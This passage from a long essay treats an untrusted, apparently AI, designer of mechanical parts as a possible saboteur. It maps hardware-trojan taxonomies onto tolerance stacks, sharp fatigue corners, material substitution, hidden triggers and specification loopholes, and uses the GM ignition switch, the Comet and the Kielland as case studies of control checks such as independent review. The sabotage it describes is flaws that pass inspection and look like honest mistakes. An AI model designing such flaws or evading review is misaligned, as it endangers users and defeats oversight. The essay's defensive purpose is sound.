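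The damage can fall on the printed part, the printer or the surroundings. The authors divide harm to the part itself into three kinds:

- **Fit and form:** the part has the wrong shape, size or mass. A trial assembly or a measurement should find this, and the usual cost is delay.
- **Function:** the part looks right but is too weak, conducts heat poorly or otherwise performs badly. Finding this takes a test of the property concerned.
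- **Contamination:** the part contains a foreign object or a harmful substance. X-ray and chemical inspection are the natural checks.

Among flaws that affect function, Yampolskiy and colleagues distinguish loss of strength from loss of fatigue life. *Fatigue* is cracking under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part. A single pull to the specified load can find a part that is too weak, but it gives little information about whether a part would crack after a million smaller loads. In an experiment they describe, researchers altered the design file of a drone propeller to shorten its fatigue life. The printed propeller broke after a few minutes of normal flight, and the drone crashed. If an inspector finds a fatigue crack in time, the owner only has to pay to replace the part early.

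An intruder could alter a propeller's shape on the designer's computer, on the network or inside the printer, and Yampolskiy and colleagues count all three as one method. Although most of their taxonomy's examples involve break-ins, this grouping makes it useful for studying an untrusted designer, who can make the same change without breaking into anything.

### Five kinds of mechanical flaw on the trojan axes

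Neither taxonomy was made for an AI that designs brackets. Five kinds of flaw cover most of what such a designer could do:

- A harmful **tolerance stack** comes from the combined variation that the drawings permit. Each part is within its limits, but some assemblies jam, leak or work loose.
- **Fatigue-critical geometry** is a shape that concentrates repeated stress, such as the bracket's 1 mm inside radius.
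- **Material substitution** puts a different alloy, grade or treatment in place of the one the strength calculation assumed.
- A **hidden trigger** makes the product fail or misbehave only under a particular condition, such as a certain temperature or a date.
- A **specification loophole** is a gap or weak requirement that allows a harmful design to count as correct. The bracket's missing salt requirement is an example.

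The table below places them on the six axes. The placements are by analogy, and a particular case might belong elsewhere.

| Axis | Tolerance stack | Fatigue-critical geometry | Material substitution | Hidden trigger | Specification loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion phase | Design | Design | Design or fabrication | Usually design | Specification |
| Abstraction level | Assembly drawing | CAD model and part drawing | Parts list or delivered metal | Part, circuit or software | Requirements |
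| Activation | Always on in the affected assemblies | Always on, with damage building up | Always on, though heat or salt may speed up the harm | Triggered | When use goes beyond what the specification covers |
| Effect | Degraded performance or a jam | Degraded performance, then fracture | Degraded performance | Any | Anything the requirements fail to rule out |
| Location | Where parts meet | Corners, holes and joints | One part or a whole batch | One component or several | The whole product |
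| Physical character | Parametric | Parametric | Parametric | Functional or parametric | No departure from the specification |
| Check to start with | A second calculation of the combined variation | A separate fatigue analysis and cyclic tests | Laboratory analysis of delivered parts | Tests beyond the specified conditions and review of any control code | Requirements written from the intended use by someone else |

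Only hidden triggers closely resemble the usual trojan in a chip. Tolerance stacks, fatigue-critical geometry and material substitution are parametric flaws that need no trigger, so research on the rarer parametric trojans is more relevant to them. Loopholes fit the comparison worst, because an inspector could find no departure from the specification in the finished product.

### Gradual changes and missing triggers

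Some trojans in digital circuits are easier to define than a deliberate flaw in a bracket, because each output should be 0 or 1 and a functional trojan consists of components that somebody added or removed. A bracket's strength changes gradually with its dimensions. Bending stress in the flat plate varies with 1/*h*², where *h* is the thickness, so under the vibration load the safety factor falls from 2.4 at 5 mm to about 2.0 at 4.5 mm, 1.6 at 4 mm and 1.2 at 3.5 mm. At 3 mm it is about 0.9 and the plate bends permanently. None of the thinner plates contains an extra piece for a reviewer to find, and an honest designer might choose 4 mm to save weight.

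A reviewer therefore has to decide how much margin is enough, and it is best if someone other than the designer makes that decision before seeing the drawing. Tests should also measure the margin. All the plates of 3.5 mm or more would survive the specified load once, but increasing the load until they bend would show which had the least strength to spare.

The lack of a separate trigger changes where an investigator should look. A triggered trojan needs extra circuitry to recognise its trigger condition. That circuitry is idle most of the time, so some detection methods search for parts of a chip that are seldom active. A bracket with a sharp corner has no idle part, because the flaw is in its shape and ordinary vibration damages it from the first day.

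Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a similar always-on trojan, in which altered dimensions make some paths in a chip more likely to fail. Even this trojan resembles the bracket only loosely, because they suggest placing it on paths the chip rarely uses, while the bracket's corner carries load whenever the motor runs.

The missing trigger also helps defenders. A test that doesn't activate a dormant trojan may miss it, but the bracket's radius is always 1 mm, so anybody with a radius gauge can measure it on the day the bracket arrives. To recognize the flaw, the inspector needs to know that the radius should have been 3 mm.

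### No trusted reference

A *trusted reference* is a version of the design or product that engineers know to be sound and can compare with another. Most methods that look for trojans by measuring a finished chip's power use, delay or heat need one, according to Shakya and colleagues. If *I* is the current that a chip draws, Tehranipoor gives the sensitivity of a current test as

sensitivity = (*I*ₜₐₘₚₑᵣₑ𝒹 − *I*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ) / *I*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ × 100%.

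The calculation requires the current of a sound chip. Engineers can obtain it by measuring a sample of chips, then taking a few apart layer by layer to confirm that they contain no trojan. The confirmed chips' measurements become the reference for the rest. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar also describe a method in which engineers exhaustively test several randomly chosen chips and accept them as sound if their results agree. This method assumes that the attacker altered only some of the chips.

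Both methods can work against a dishonest factory, but they are much weaker against a dishonest designer. Taking a chip apart and comparing it with the approved design shows that the factory followed the design, which already contains the trojan. Randomly chosen chips agree because they all carry the same flaw. The bracket has the same problem, since its inspectors compare it with the designer's drawing. Yampolskiy and colleagues point out that comparing a printed part with its blueprint cannot reveal the sabotage if someone has altered the blueprint. The Swiss signals office was in a similar position with its Crypto machine, because the manual it used for comparison came from the manufacturer.

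Tehranipoor suggests using the specification as the reference for a purchased circuit block. In *formal verification*, software then proves that the circuit has stated properties. The proof covers only those properties, and Shakya and colleagues warn that a trojan might satisfy all of them. A mechanical specification gives even less to compare with. It may require the bracket to hold a 4 kg motor for ten years, but somebody has to work out what radius that needs.

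Another approach is to look for oddities within the design. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) describes software that learns the common patterns of connections in a circuit and ranks the parts that depart from them most. It doesn't need a reference copy. The paper's threat model includes a malicious outside design house, so the method addresses much of the problem of an untrusted designer. But the threat model excludes altered specifications and changes to the properties of individual transistors. Most of the mechanical flaws in the table are closer to those cases. A single bracket also has too few features for software to learn what is normal. A company with hundreds of older brackets that have lasted well in service could compare a new one with them, provided the loads and materials are similar.

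For an unfamiliar part, the company may have to create its own reference. If a second engineer already derives the load cases independently, that engineer could also work out the thickness and radius without seeing the first design. The two brackets may look different, because many shapes can do the job, so it is more useful to compare their performance. The second engineer can then calculate the stress, fatigue life and safety margin for both.

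## Tolerance stacks and thin margins

An engineer who recalculates the stress in a bracket usually starts from the dimensions on the drawing, but no factory makes a part to exactly those dimensions. The *tolerance* is how much a real dimension may differ from the nominal value on the drawing. If a spacer's thickness is 10.00 ± 0.10 mm, inspectors accept anything from 9.90 to 10.10 mm. *Clearance* is the space between parts that lets them fit together or move. In a *tolerance stack*, the permitted variations of several parts combine and can use up the clearance.

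Suppose the fan in the ventilation unit turns on a shaft that carries five of these spacers, side by side between two fixed stops. The stops are exactly 50.30 mm apart and the nominal thicknesses add up to 50.00 mm, which leaves a clearance of 0.30 mm. If the actual thicknesses add up to more than 50.30 mm, the spacers *interfere*. Either the assembler can't fit them, or the assembler forces them in and the fan binds.

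### Two ways to add up tolerances

The *worst-case* method adds the tolerances. Five spacers at 0.10 mm give 0.50 mm, which is more than the clearance, so some sets of acceptable spacers will not fit. To guarantee a fit, the designer would have to tighten each tolerance to 0.06 mm, and the spacers would cost more. Scholz (1995) points out in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review written at Boeing, that if the worst-case total is within the clearance and every part is within its limits, every assembly fits with mathematical certainty.

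The *root-sum-square* method takes the square root of the summed squares:

*T* = √(*T*₁² + *T*₂² + … + *T*₅²) = √(5 × 0.10²) ≈ 0.22 mm.

The spacers fit with margin left over under the root-sum-square method, which gives a smaller result than the worst case because thick and thin spacers partly cancel. The gap between the two results widens as parts are added, since the worst case grows in proportion to the number of parts and the root-sum-square value grows only with its square root. For twenty such spacers, the worst case is 2.00 mm and the root-sum-square value is 0.45 mm.

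The cancellation depends on the thicknesses varying independently and each centring on its nominal value. Engineers usually also assume that the thicknesses follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution whose standard deviation (typical spread) is a third of the tolerance, which puts 99.7% of spacers within their limits. The total thickness then has a standard deviation of 0.033 × √5 ≈ 0.075 mm. The clearance is about four times that, so roughly 3 assemblies in 100,000 interfere.

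Scholz says a true worst-case stack should be extremely rare and "usually occurs only when it is realized deliberately." He contrasts the assumption of randomness with someone maliciously picking the worst parts. Root-sum-square therefore assumes there is no sabotage. That is reasonable in an honest factory, but a control protocol is meant for cases where the assumption is false.

### When every part runs slightly large

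Parts also drift from nominal for innocent reasons. Whitney explains in the MIT lecture notes *Variation in Assemblies* (2004) that machinists cutting a part down to size tend to stop as soon as it comes within tolerance, so their parts run large. Scholz also cites tool wear and a preference for oversized parts, which a shop can rework, whereas undersized ones are scrap. The difference between the average size and the nominal size is the *mean shift*. Five identical spacers probably come off the same machine and have the same shift, so in a stack their shifts add up instead of cancelling.

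Suppose the machine is very consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.017 mm, but its spacers average 0.05 mm too thick. Five of them use up 0.25 mm of the clearance on average. The remaining 0.05 mm is about 1.3 standard deviations of the stack's total thickness, so about 9% of assemblies interfere, about 3,000 times as many as before.

| | Centred batch | Shifted batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0 | 0.05 mm |
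| Standard deviation | 0.033 mm | 0.017 mm |
| Spacers outside their limits | 0.27% | 0.13% |
| Cp | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cpk | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Assemblies that interfere | 0.003% | 9% |

Factories use the indices Cp and Cpk to summarise how well a process holds its tolerance. Cp is the full width of the tolerance range divided by six standard deviations. It doesn't take the average into account, so it is twice as high for the shifted batch as for the centred one. Cpk is the distance from the average to the nearer limit divided by three standard deviations, and it is the same for both batches. A buyer who asked for a Cpk of at least 1.0 would accept both.

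Inspecting the spacers one at a time doesn't catch the fault either, because nearly every spacer in the shifted batch is within its limits. The fault is only in their combined size, which nobody measures until assembly.

A few prototypes are unlikely to reveal it. If the workshop builds three fans from the shifted batch, there is about a 75% chance that all three will fit together without trouble. It would need to build 32 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one interfere. Hand-built prototypes are probably even less likely to reveal the problem, because the workshop may make their spacers with unusual care, and a fitter who finds a set too tight can swap one spacer for a thinner one without looking into the cause.

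A stack like this is an unreliable way for an adversarial designer to cause failures. The designer chooses the tolerances but usually not the machine's average, and if the factory holds that average at nominal, almost every fan works. The flaw is attractive because it is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. A textbook calculation supports the drawing, and an honest designer trying to save money could easily have produced the same one. The calculation's weakness is also well known. *A statistical approach for robust tolerance design* (2019) notes that the root-sum-square result gives no protection when parts are not reasonably close to nominal.

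### Checking the gap

The easiest check is for someone other than the designer to calculate the worst-case sum for every gap whose loss could cause injury. For the spacers, this takes one line. Whitney noted in 2004 that standards covered the tolerances of single parts but not of assemblies, so a drawing can reach the factory without this calculation. The reviewer should also decide which gaps are critical, because a designer who wanted to avoid the calculation could leave the important one off the list.

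Engineers often multiply the root-sum-square value by a safety factor of about 1.5 when worst-case tolerances would cost too much. Scholz traces one version of this factor to the observation that production operators, when asked what limits they can hold, usually state about two thirds of the true spread. The factor raises the spacers' total to 0.34 mm, enough to flag the design. But the factor is a rule of thumb, and Adragna, Pillet and colleagues (2010) warn in *Inertial tolerancing and capability indices in an assembly production* that it will still fail for some combinations of parts.

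Scholz also gives a formula that deals with the shift directly. If *k* is the largest shift the buyer will allow, as a fraction of each tolerance, then

*T* = *k* × (worst-case total) + (1 − *k*) × (root-sum-square total).

For the shifted batch, *k* is 0.5 and the total is 0.36 mm, so the design fails. If the buyer limits the shift to a fifth of the tolerance (0.02 mm), the total falls to 0.28 mm and the design passes with the same tolerances.

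Such a limit works only if somebody enforces it by measuring parts. Many factories use a gauge that only accepts or rejects each part, and it would reject only about one shifted spacer in 740. Averaging the measured thickness of five spacers would expose the shift almost at once, since that average is typically within about 0.007 mm of the machine's true average. The measuring instrument must also be accurate. The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror relied on a faulty one, and the error was discovered only after launch.

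Adragna and colleagues limit shift and spread together by setting a maximum for *I* = √(*σ*² + *δ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* the mean shift. *I* is 0.033 mm for the centred batch and 0.053 mm for the shifted one, so a limit of 0.034 mm would accept the first and reject the second. If all five spacers have the same shift and spread, a batch that meets this limit would make at most about 6 assemblies in 10,000 interfere.

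Prototypes reveal much more when the workshop builds them at the tolerance limits. Five spacers deliberately made at 10.10 mm total 50.50 mm, and the problem appears at the first attempt to fit them. Five at 9.90 mm leave 0.80 mm of free play, and running the fan with them shows whether it rattles. Someone independent of the designer should order these parts.

### The General Motors ignition switch

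A single part can also have too little margin between what it can withstand and what it meets in use. The ignition switch that General Motors (GM) fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and related small cars is a well-documented example. A spring-loaded plunger held the key in the Run position, and the specification required a torque, or turning force, of 20 ± 5 newton-centimetres (N·cm) to move it to Accessory. If the key slipped out of Run, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy.

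GM's supplier, Delphi, found the ignition switch's torque too low before production began. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, quoting the inquiry GM later commissioned, says a Delphi engineer reported a reading as low as 9.5 N·cm in February 2002. The engineer warned that a fix could crack other parts of the switch, wear it out early and harm its electrical functions. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible, replied that Delphi should do nothing if raising the torque would "destroy this switch", and he approved the switch for production. Slides in McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) list 9.24 N·cm for a switch from a 2005 car and 17.57 N·cm for a new replacement, whose plunger is 1.6 mm longer.

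GM's engineers eventually calculated how hard a key ring would pull on the ignition switch when a car hit a pothole. According to the internal slides in General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), a ring with three keys and a remote control weighed 92 g. The harshest pothole in GM's tests produced an acceleration of 13.1 times gravity, which would make the ring pull on the switch like a 1.21 kg weight. The slides also list the weight needed to turn the key, which varies with the position of the steering column.

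| Switch torque | Weight that turns the key | Weight divided by pothole load |
|---|---|---|
| 20 N·cm (nominal) | 1.63–1.89 kg | 1.4–1.6 |
| 15 N·cm (lowest permitted) | 1.22–1.42 kg | 1.0–1.2 |
| 10 N·cm (close to the 2005 switch) | 0.82–0.94 kg | 0.7–0.8 |

These margins are approximate because the engineers took the acceleration from a different car and treated a brief jolt as a steady weight. They also suspected that drivers' knees were knocking the keys in some crashes. Still, the table suggests that the specification left little margin, since a switch at the lowest permitted torque would barely have held. The switch GM fitted had no margin on such a road.

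Finding this out took more than a decade. In October 2004 GM opened a problem report about keys that could turn while the car was moving, then closed it without action under a code meaning the part met requirements. By February 2005 a company notice was telling dealers, but not customers, that low torque was the cause, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). The notice suggested that owners remove unessential items from their key chains. A presentation the next month offered two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch.

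Anton Valukas, the lawyer who led GM's inquiry, explained part of the delay to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not consider them a safety problem, and those who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags. So they argued about whether a fix was worth its cost.

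In April 2006 a version with a longer plunger and a new spring passed its validation tests. DeGiorgio approved the change but kept the old part number, so GM's records listed strong and weak switches as the same part. GM's slides show reports of possible key rotation falling from 19.6 per 100,000 cars a year for the 2005 model to 1.3 for the 2007 model. Investigators who believed the switch had never changed couldn't explain the drop, and DeGiorgio told them he had not changed it. In May 2012 GM's staff measured the torque in 44 cars at a salvage yard, and the company's later analysis showed a clear difference between switches from before and after about November 2006.

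In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart, compared them, and found that the design had changed. Delphi confirmed the change that October, and GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* puts the delay at 11 years and the number of cars at about 2.6 million.

Guarino (2014), in *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch*, reported at least 13 deaths. The later total was probably much higher. *Anton valukas gm report earnings* gives 124 deaths for which GM paid compensation, but it is a garbled copy of an encyclopedia article and therefore an unreliable source.

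Testing one production switch with a torque gauge would have revealed this flaw without any statistics, because the reading would have been far below the 15 N·cm minimum. The shifted spacers would have passed a comparable inspection. GM had no rule requiring a second person to approve any part below specification, and no rule requiring a new part number for every design change. Both rules would also restrict an adversarial designer, who would otherwise need only the authority that DeGiorgio had.

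### Evidence about intent

The inquiry found there was "no question" that DeGiorgio knew the torque was too low when he approved the switch, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). But his later approval of a stronger plunger is hard to reconcile with sabotage, since someone who wanted cars to stall would have had no reason to approve it. He more likely hid the repair to conceal his earlier decision, although the record doesn't prove that motive either.

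According to Automotive World, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the inquiry GM had commissioned found no conspiracy to cover up the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost. In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the longer plunger of 2006 already existed as a design in 2001. He said the investigators had not looked hard enough into why GM left it out. Valukas left questions of civil and criminal liability to the authorities and the courts.

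Under a *Consent Order* (2014) with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), GM paid $35 million for failing to report the defect within the five working days the law allows. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* describes this as the largest civil penalty to result from an NHTSA investigation of recall violations. Because the penalty was for late reporting, it provides no evidence about why the switch was weak.

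A saboteur could have left almost the same records up to 2006: a reading below the limit, a plausible warning that a fix would damage something else, and one engineer's approval. The switch was already weak when it left the factory, so its flaw was easier to find than one in a part that passes every measurement when new and weakens in service.

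## Fatigue-critical geometry and delayed failure

Fatigue, or cracking under repeated loads, is a common way for a sound-looking part to weaken in service. Some products weaken in other ways, such as rocket propellant, which degrades with age, but fatigue depends heavily on shape, which the designer controls directly.

### How a crack starts and grows

A fatigue crack usually starts at a weak spot on the surface, where repeated stress makes the metal slip back and forth until it separates. Engineers call this stage *initiation*. A scratch or a bad weld can shorten or eliminate it. During *growth*, each load cycle opens the crack and lengthens it, often by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Less and less sound metal carries the load, until the remainder breaks suddenly. In a smooth part under low stress, initiation takes most of the life, so inspectors may find nothing for years and then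 have little time to act.

To measure resistance to fatigue, engineers load many samples repeatedly at different stresses and count the cycles until each one breaks. The resulting plot is the *stress-life curve*, and over much of its range it follows a power law:

*N* = *C* / *S*ᵐ.

Here *N* is the number of cycles to failure, *S* is the size of the repeated stress, and *C* and *m* are constants that come from the tests. The exponent *m* makes life very sensitive to stress. If *m* is 5, a 10% increase in stress shortens the life by 38%.

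### What a sharper hole does

Cracks tend to start where the stress is highest. When a machine pulls on a plate with a hole in it, the load has to pass around the hole and crowds together at its sides. The *stress concentration factor*, *K*, is the peak stress there divided by the stress far from the hole. For an elliptical hole in a wide plate, with the load at right angles to the hole's width,

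*K* = 1 + 2√(*a*/*ρ*),

where *a* is half the hole's width and *ρ* is the radius of the curve at each end of that width, called the tip radius.

A round hole with a half-width of 10 mm also has a tip radius of 10 mm, so *K* is 3. Flattening the hole to half its height, without changing its width, reduces the tip radius to 2.5 mm and raises *K* to 5. With an exponent of 5, the fatigue life falls by a factor of (5/3)⁵, or about 13.

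| | Round hole | Flattened hole |
|---|---|---|
| Width and height | 20 × 20 mm | 20 × 10 mm |
| Tip radius | 10 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Stress concentration factor | 3 | 5 |
| Peak stress if the plate carries 50 MPa | 150 MPa | 250 MPa |
| Relative fatigue life | 1 | about 1/13 |

The thirteenfold loss depends on the exponent. Life would fall by a factor of less than five with an exponent of 3, and about 165 with an exponent of 10. A reviewer therefore needs test data for the actual alloy. The formula also tends to overstate the harm from very small radii, because a peak stress in a tiny volume of metal does less damage than the same stress over a larger volume.

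The flattened hole can look like the better design because it removes half as much metal as the round one. Both holes leave the same width of plate on either side, so a hand calculation that divides the load by the remaining cross-section gives the same stress for both. Finite element analysis can also miss the difference in peak stress if the elements near the hole are too large, because the software averages out the peak. A second analyst can check this by making the elements smaller until the peak stress stops changing.

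The ellipse formula doesn't apply to the bracket's inside corner, so engineers use published charts instead. If reducing the radius from 3 mm to 1 mm raises the peak stress by a fifth, then with an exponent of 5, a bracket that would have lasted ten years would last about four.

### Why a strength test can still pass

The plate's metal is *ductile*, so it stretches considerably before it breaks. Suppose both plates are made of the bracket's aluminium alloy, which begins to deform permanently near 275 MPa, and a laboratory pulls each with three times its working load. The formula gives a peak stress of 450 MPa at the round hole and 750 MPa at the flattened one, but neither hole reaches that stress because the metal at the edge begins to stretch permanently at about 275 MPa and the metal beside it takes up the extra load. Most of the plate is still well below 275 MPa, so both plates pass.

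If the laboratory kept increasing the load, each plate would break when nearly all the metal beside the hole had reached its limit. Both plates have the same amount of metal there, so they would break at about the same load. A brittle material such as glass cannot relieve the peak stress by stretching, so a strength test could reveal the sharper hole in a glass plate. To find it in a ductile part, engineers need a test that applies the load many times.

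### The de Havilland Comet

The Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, so its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure than was usual at the time. *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report of the public inquiry into two Comet crashes, states that the manufacturer, de Havilland, tested the cabin to twice its working pressure, although the rules required only one and a third times. The company believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness requirements, agreed.

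In January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. G-ALYY broke up near Naples in April, killing 21. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to simulate flights. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin burst after the equivalent of another 1,830.

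| Cabin | Highest earlier pressure, relative to working pressure | Pressurisations before failure | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1.33 | 1,290 | By a window for a radio aerial, in the cabin roof |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 1.33 | 900 | Unknown, as little wreckage was recovered |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1.33 | 3,060 | Corner of a cabin window |
| De Havilland's test section | 2 | about 18,000 | Corner of a window |

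In G-ALYP, experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner of the aerial window. The inquiry thought the break probably began there but could not be certain. The opposite corner had a small crack from manufacture, and the builders had drilled a hole to stop it spreading. No witness could identify any fatigue at that crack.

Both lost aircraft had recently passed a static test at 1.33 times working pressure, G-ALYP two months before its crash and G-ALYY less than eight weeks before. Each cabin had probably used up most of its fatigue life by the time it was tested.

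De Havilland had calculated a stress of about 193 MPa near the window corners, averaged over 50 to 75 mm of the cabin's skin. Measurements on G-ALYU led to an estimate of about 296 MPa right at the edge. De Havilland doubted this estimate because the test section had survived twice the working pressure, which would then have produced about 593 MPa, roughly 30% more than the alloy could bear. The inquiry's technical assessors explained that the alloy was ductile, so the metal at the corners had stretched before the stress could get that high, just as it does at the edge of the flattened hole.

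### The misleading test section

De Havilland built the test section, the front 26 feet of a cabin, for strength tests during the Comet's development. In 1953, more than a year after the aircraft received its full certificate, the company used the same section for a fatigue test. The planned service life was 10,000 flights. The section lasted about 18,000 pressurisations, about six times as many as G-ALYU and 14 to 20 times as many as the two aircraft that crashed.

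The earlier overload, which passenger Comets never went through, helps explain the difference. When the engineers released the pressure, the metal at the window corners stayed slightly stretched while the skin around it pulled back towards its original size. This squeezed the corners and lowered the peak stress in every later pressurisation. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the overload also changed the properties of the metal, an effect called cold-working.

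The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report calls the overload at least a partial explanation for the difference, but notes that there could be no direct proof. A stiff bulkhead close to the test section's windows may also have changed the stress around them. Nominally identical structures under high stress can also differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more. This natural variation, called *scatter*, would help a saboteur because one early failure can look like bad luck. It also makes a single long-lived specimen weak evidence about a whole fleet.

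De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, knew that an earlier overload might lengthen the test section's fatigue life, but he judged that 18,000 pressurisations left enough margin that the effect didn't matter. The inquiry considered this reasonable given what engineers then knew, and nobody suggested that anyone had wilfully taken unnecessary risks. An adversarial designer could use the same argument to defend reusing a specimen, so someone other than the designer should decide whether to reuse it.

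The test also misled the investigators of the first crash. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board decided that fire was the most likely cause. De Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 pressurisations had removed any doubt about cabin fatigue. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March 1954, and G-ALYY crashed 16 days later.

According to the FAA, British rules changed in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) later applied normal operating pressures to another Comet cabin to study how cracks behave at the window corners (*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*).

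A company testing the bracket should likewise use new brackets from the production line, and it should test several because fatigue life varies from one to another. It must also avoid overloading them during the fatigue test. Fitting ten years of vibration into 200 hours means that each cycle has to do about 147 times as much damage. With an exponent of 5, that requires about 2.7 times the vibration load. The stress in the flat plate would then reach about 274 MPa, almost exactly the stress at which the alloy deforms permanently, and the stress at the inside corner would be higher still. That could invalidate the estimate of the bracket's life in service. A longer test at a lower load would give more reliable evidence.

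### The Alexander L. Kielland

The fatal cracks on the Comet formed around windows that de Havilland had tested thoroughly. The Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers in the North Sea, failed after a crack began at a non-structural fitting. One of the platform's five legs broke off in rough seas on 27 March 1980, and it capsized within 20 minutes. The accident killed 123 people, and 89 survived, according to Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2021).

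The fitting was a short tube that held a hydrophone, an underwater microphone, on a brace called D6. According to TWI, a welding research organisation, the brace was 2.6 metres in diameter and the tube 325 mm. The builders passed the tube through the wall of the brace and welded it from both sides. The welds were poor, and investigators found paint inside cracks in them, which showed that the cracks had existed since construction. Fatigue then extended the cracks around roughly two thirds of the brace's circumference before it broke. The other five braces on that leg could not carry the extra load and also failed.

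Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents Lloyd's insurers, reports that the design did not count the tube as part of the primary structure, so no material quality specification applied to it. Inspectors missed the cracks during construction. TWI gives a slightly different account, in which the steel met its specification for composition and for strength along the plate but tore easily when pulled through its thickness, because nobody had specified its strength in that direction. On either account, a certificate showing that the tube met every stated requirement would not have revealed the problem.

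The hydrophone tube shows why a fatigue review should include minor attachments. A small tube may carry almost no load, but cutting a hole for it and welding it in place creates a stress concentration in the heavily loaded brace. The conference paper *Investigation of the Alexander L. Kielland failure* (1982) concluded from a fatigue analysis that the design life of this weld was inadequate. An independent analyst could have done the same kind of calculation before construction if the tube had been on the list of places to check. The equivalent for the bracket would be a cable clip screwed into the most highly stressed part of the plate.

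Norway's commission of inquiry blamed errors in planning and construction. A group of French experts agreed that fatigue broke the brace, but thought the hydrophone tube had first hit the seabed or another vessel. The Office of the Auditor General found no evidence of such a collision and considered the commission's explanation better documented. Some people suspected an explosion, which the auditors also thought unlikely.

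### Designing for a crack that already exists

The Comet's designers used a *safe-life* approach, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and replace or repair it before then. This approach offers little protection if the estimate is wrong. Boeing and other manufacturers of the time used *fail-safe* design, in which other parts carry the load when one breaks. The FAA describes today's *damage-tolerant* design as a combination of the two. A damage-tolerant structure has to remain safe between inspections even with specified damage.

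The analysis starts by assuming that every critical part already has a crack, placed where it would do the most harm and just small enough for inspectors to miss. Engineers then calculate how quickly the crack would grow. For many aluminium alloys, a common approximation is

growth per cycle = *A* × (*S*√(π*c*))³,

where *c* is the length of the crack, *S* is the repeated stress and *A* is a constant from tests. The growth speeds up as the crack lengthens. The engineers add up the cycles until the crack is long enough to break the part, then schedule inspections so that somebody should find it well before that.

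Suppose a crack takes 20,000 flights to grow from the smallest size inspectors can find to the size that breaks the part. An inspection every 10,000 flights gives them two chances to find it. This protection is the same whether the crack started from a careless machinist's scratch, a bad weld or a corner that somebody deliberately made too sharp. An adversarial designer gains little from starting a crack early if the schedule already assumes that it started on the first day.

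The method depends on a complete list of critical places. Somebody other than the designer should write this list, as with the critical gaps in a tolerance stack. That person should start from the loads and look at every hole, weld and attachment on the parts that carry them, including minor attachments. Inspectors also have to be able to reach each place.

A *second load path* is another part that can carry the load if the first one breaks. It is the best protection against a crack that inspectors miss, but adding parts does not guarantee one. The Kielland's leg had five other braces, and all of them failed after brace D6 broke. An analyst can check for this by removing each part from the calculation in turn and seeing whether the rest would hold. The second path should also have a different shape or come from a different designer, since two copies of the same bracket would have the same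 sharp corner and might crack at about the same time.

Inspections would do little to prevent the ventilation unit's bracket from failing. The motor shakes it 50 times a second, so a crack that needs 100,000 cycles to become dangerous would do so in about 33 minutes, and no inspector could visit that often. The designer would have to keep the stress so low that a small crack would hardly grow, and add something like a steel strap to hold the motor if the bracket broke.

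The load data is the weakest point for a company with an untrusted designer. In the formula, crack growth rises with the cube of the stress. If the real stress is 50% higher than the designer reported, the crack grows more than three times as fast, and the 20,000 flights shrink to fewer than 6,000. With inspections still 10,000 flights apart, about four in ten such cracks would go from undetectable to fatal with no inspection in between. A fatigue test wouldn't reveal the mistake if the laboratory used the designer's load figures.

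Honest engineers can also lack good load data. The Kielland's crew sometimes used the anchor wires to pull the platform away from its neighbour in bad weather, and they had moored it with eight anchors instead of the ten in the operating manual. The commission concluded that waves were by far the most important load. But the Office of the Auditor General notes that there were no accurate records of how or how often the crew had moved the platform, so nobody could show how much this had sped up the crack's growth.

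A company can rely less on the designer by measuring the loads itself. For the bracket, it could fit vibration sensors to a few ventilation units for several weeks, in different buildings and at different motor speeds, and compare the readings with the designer's figure of five times gravity.

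## Material substitution and false material records

A fatigue calculation is valid only for the alloy and heat treatment it assumes. A part's metal can be wrong because the designer specified an unsuitable material, the supplier delivered something other than what the buyer ordered, or the certificate misstates the test results.

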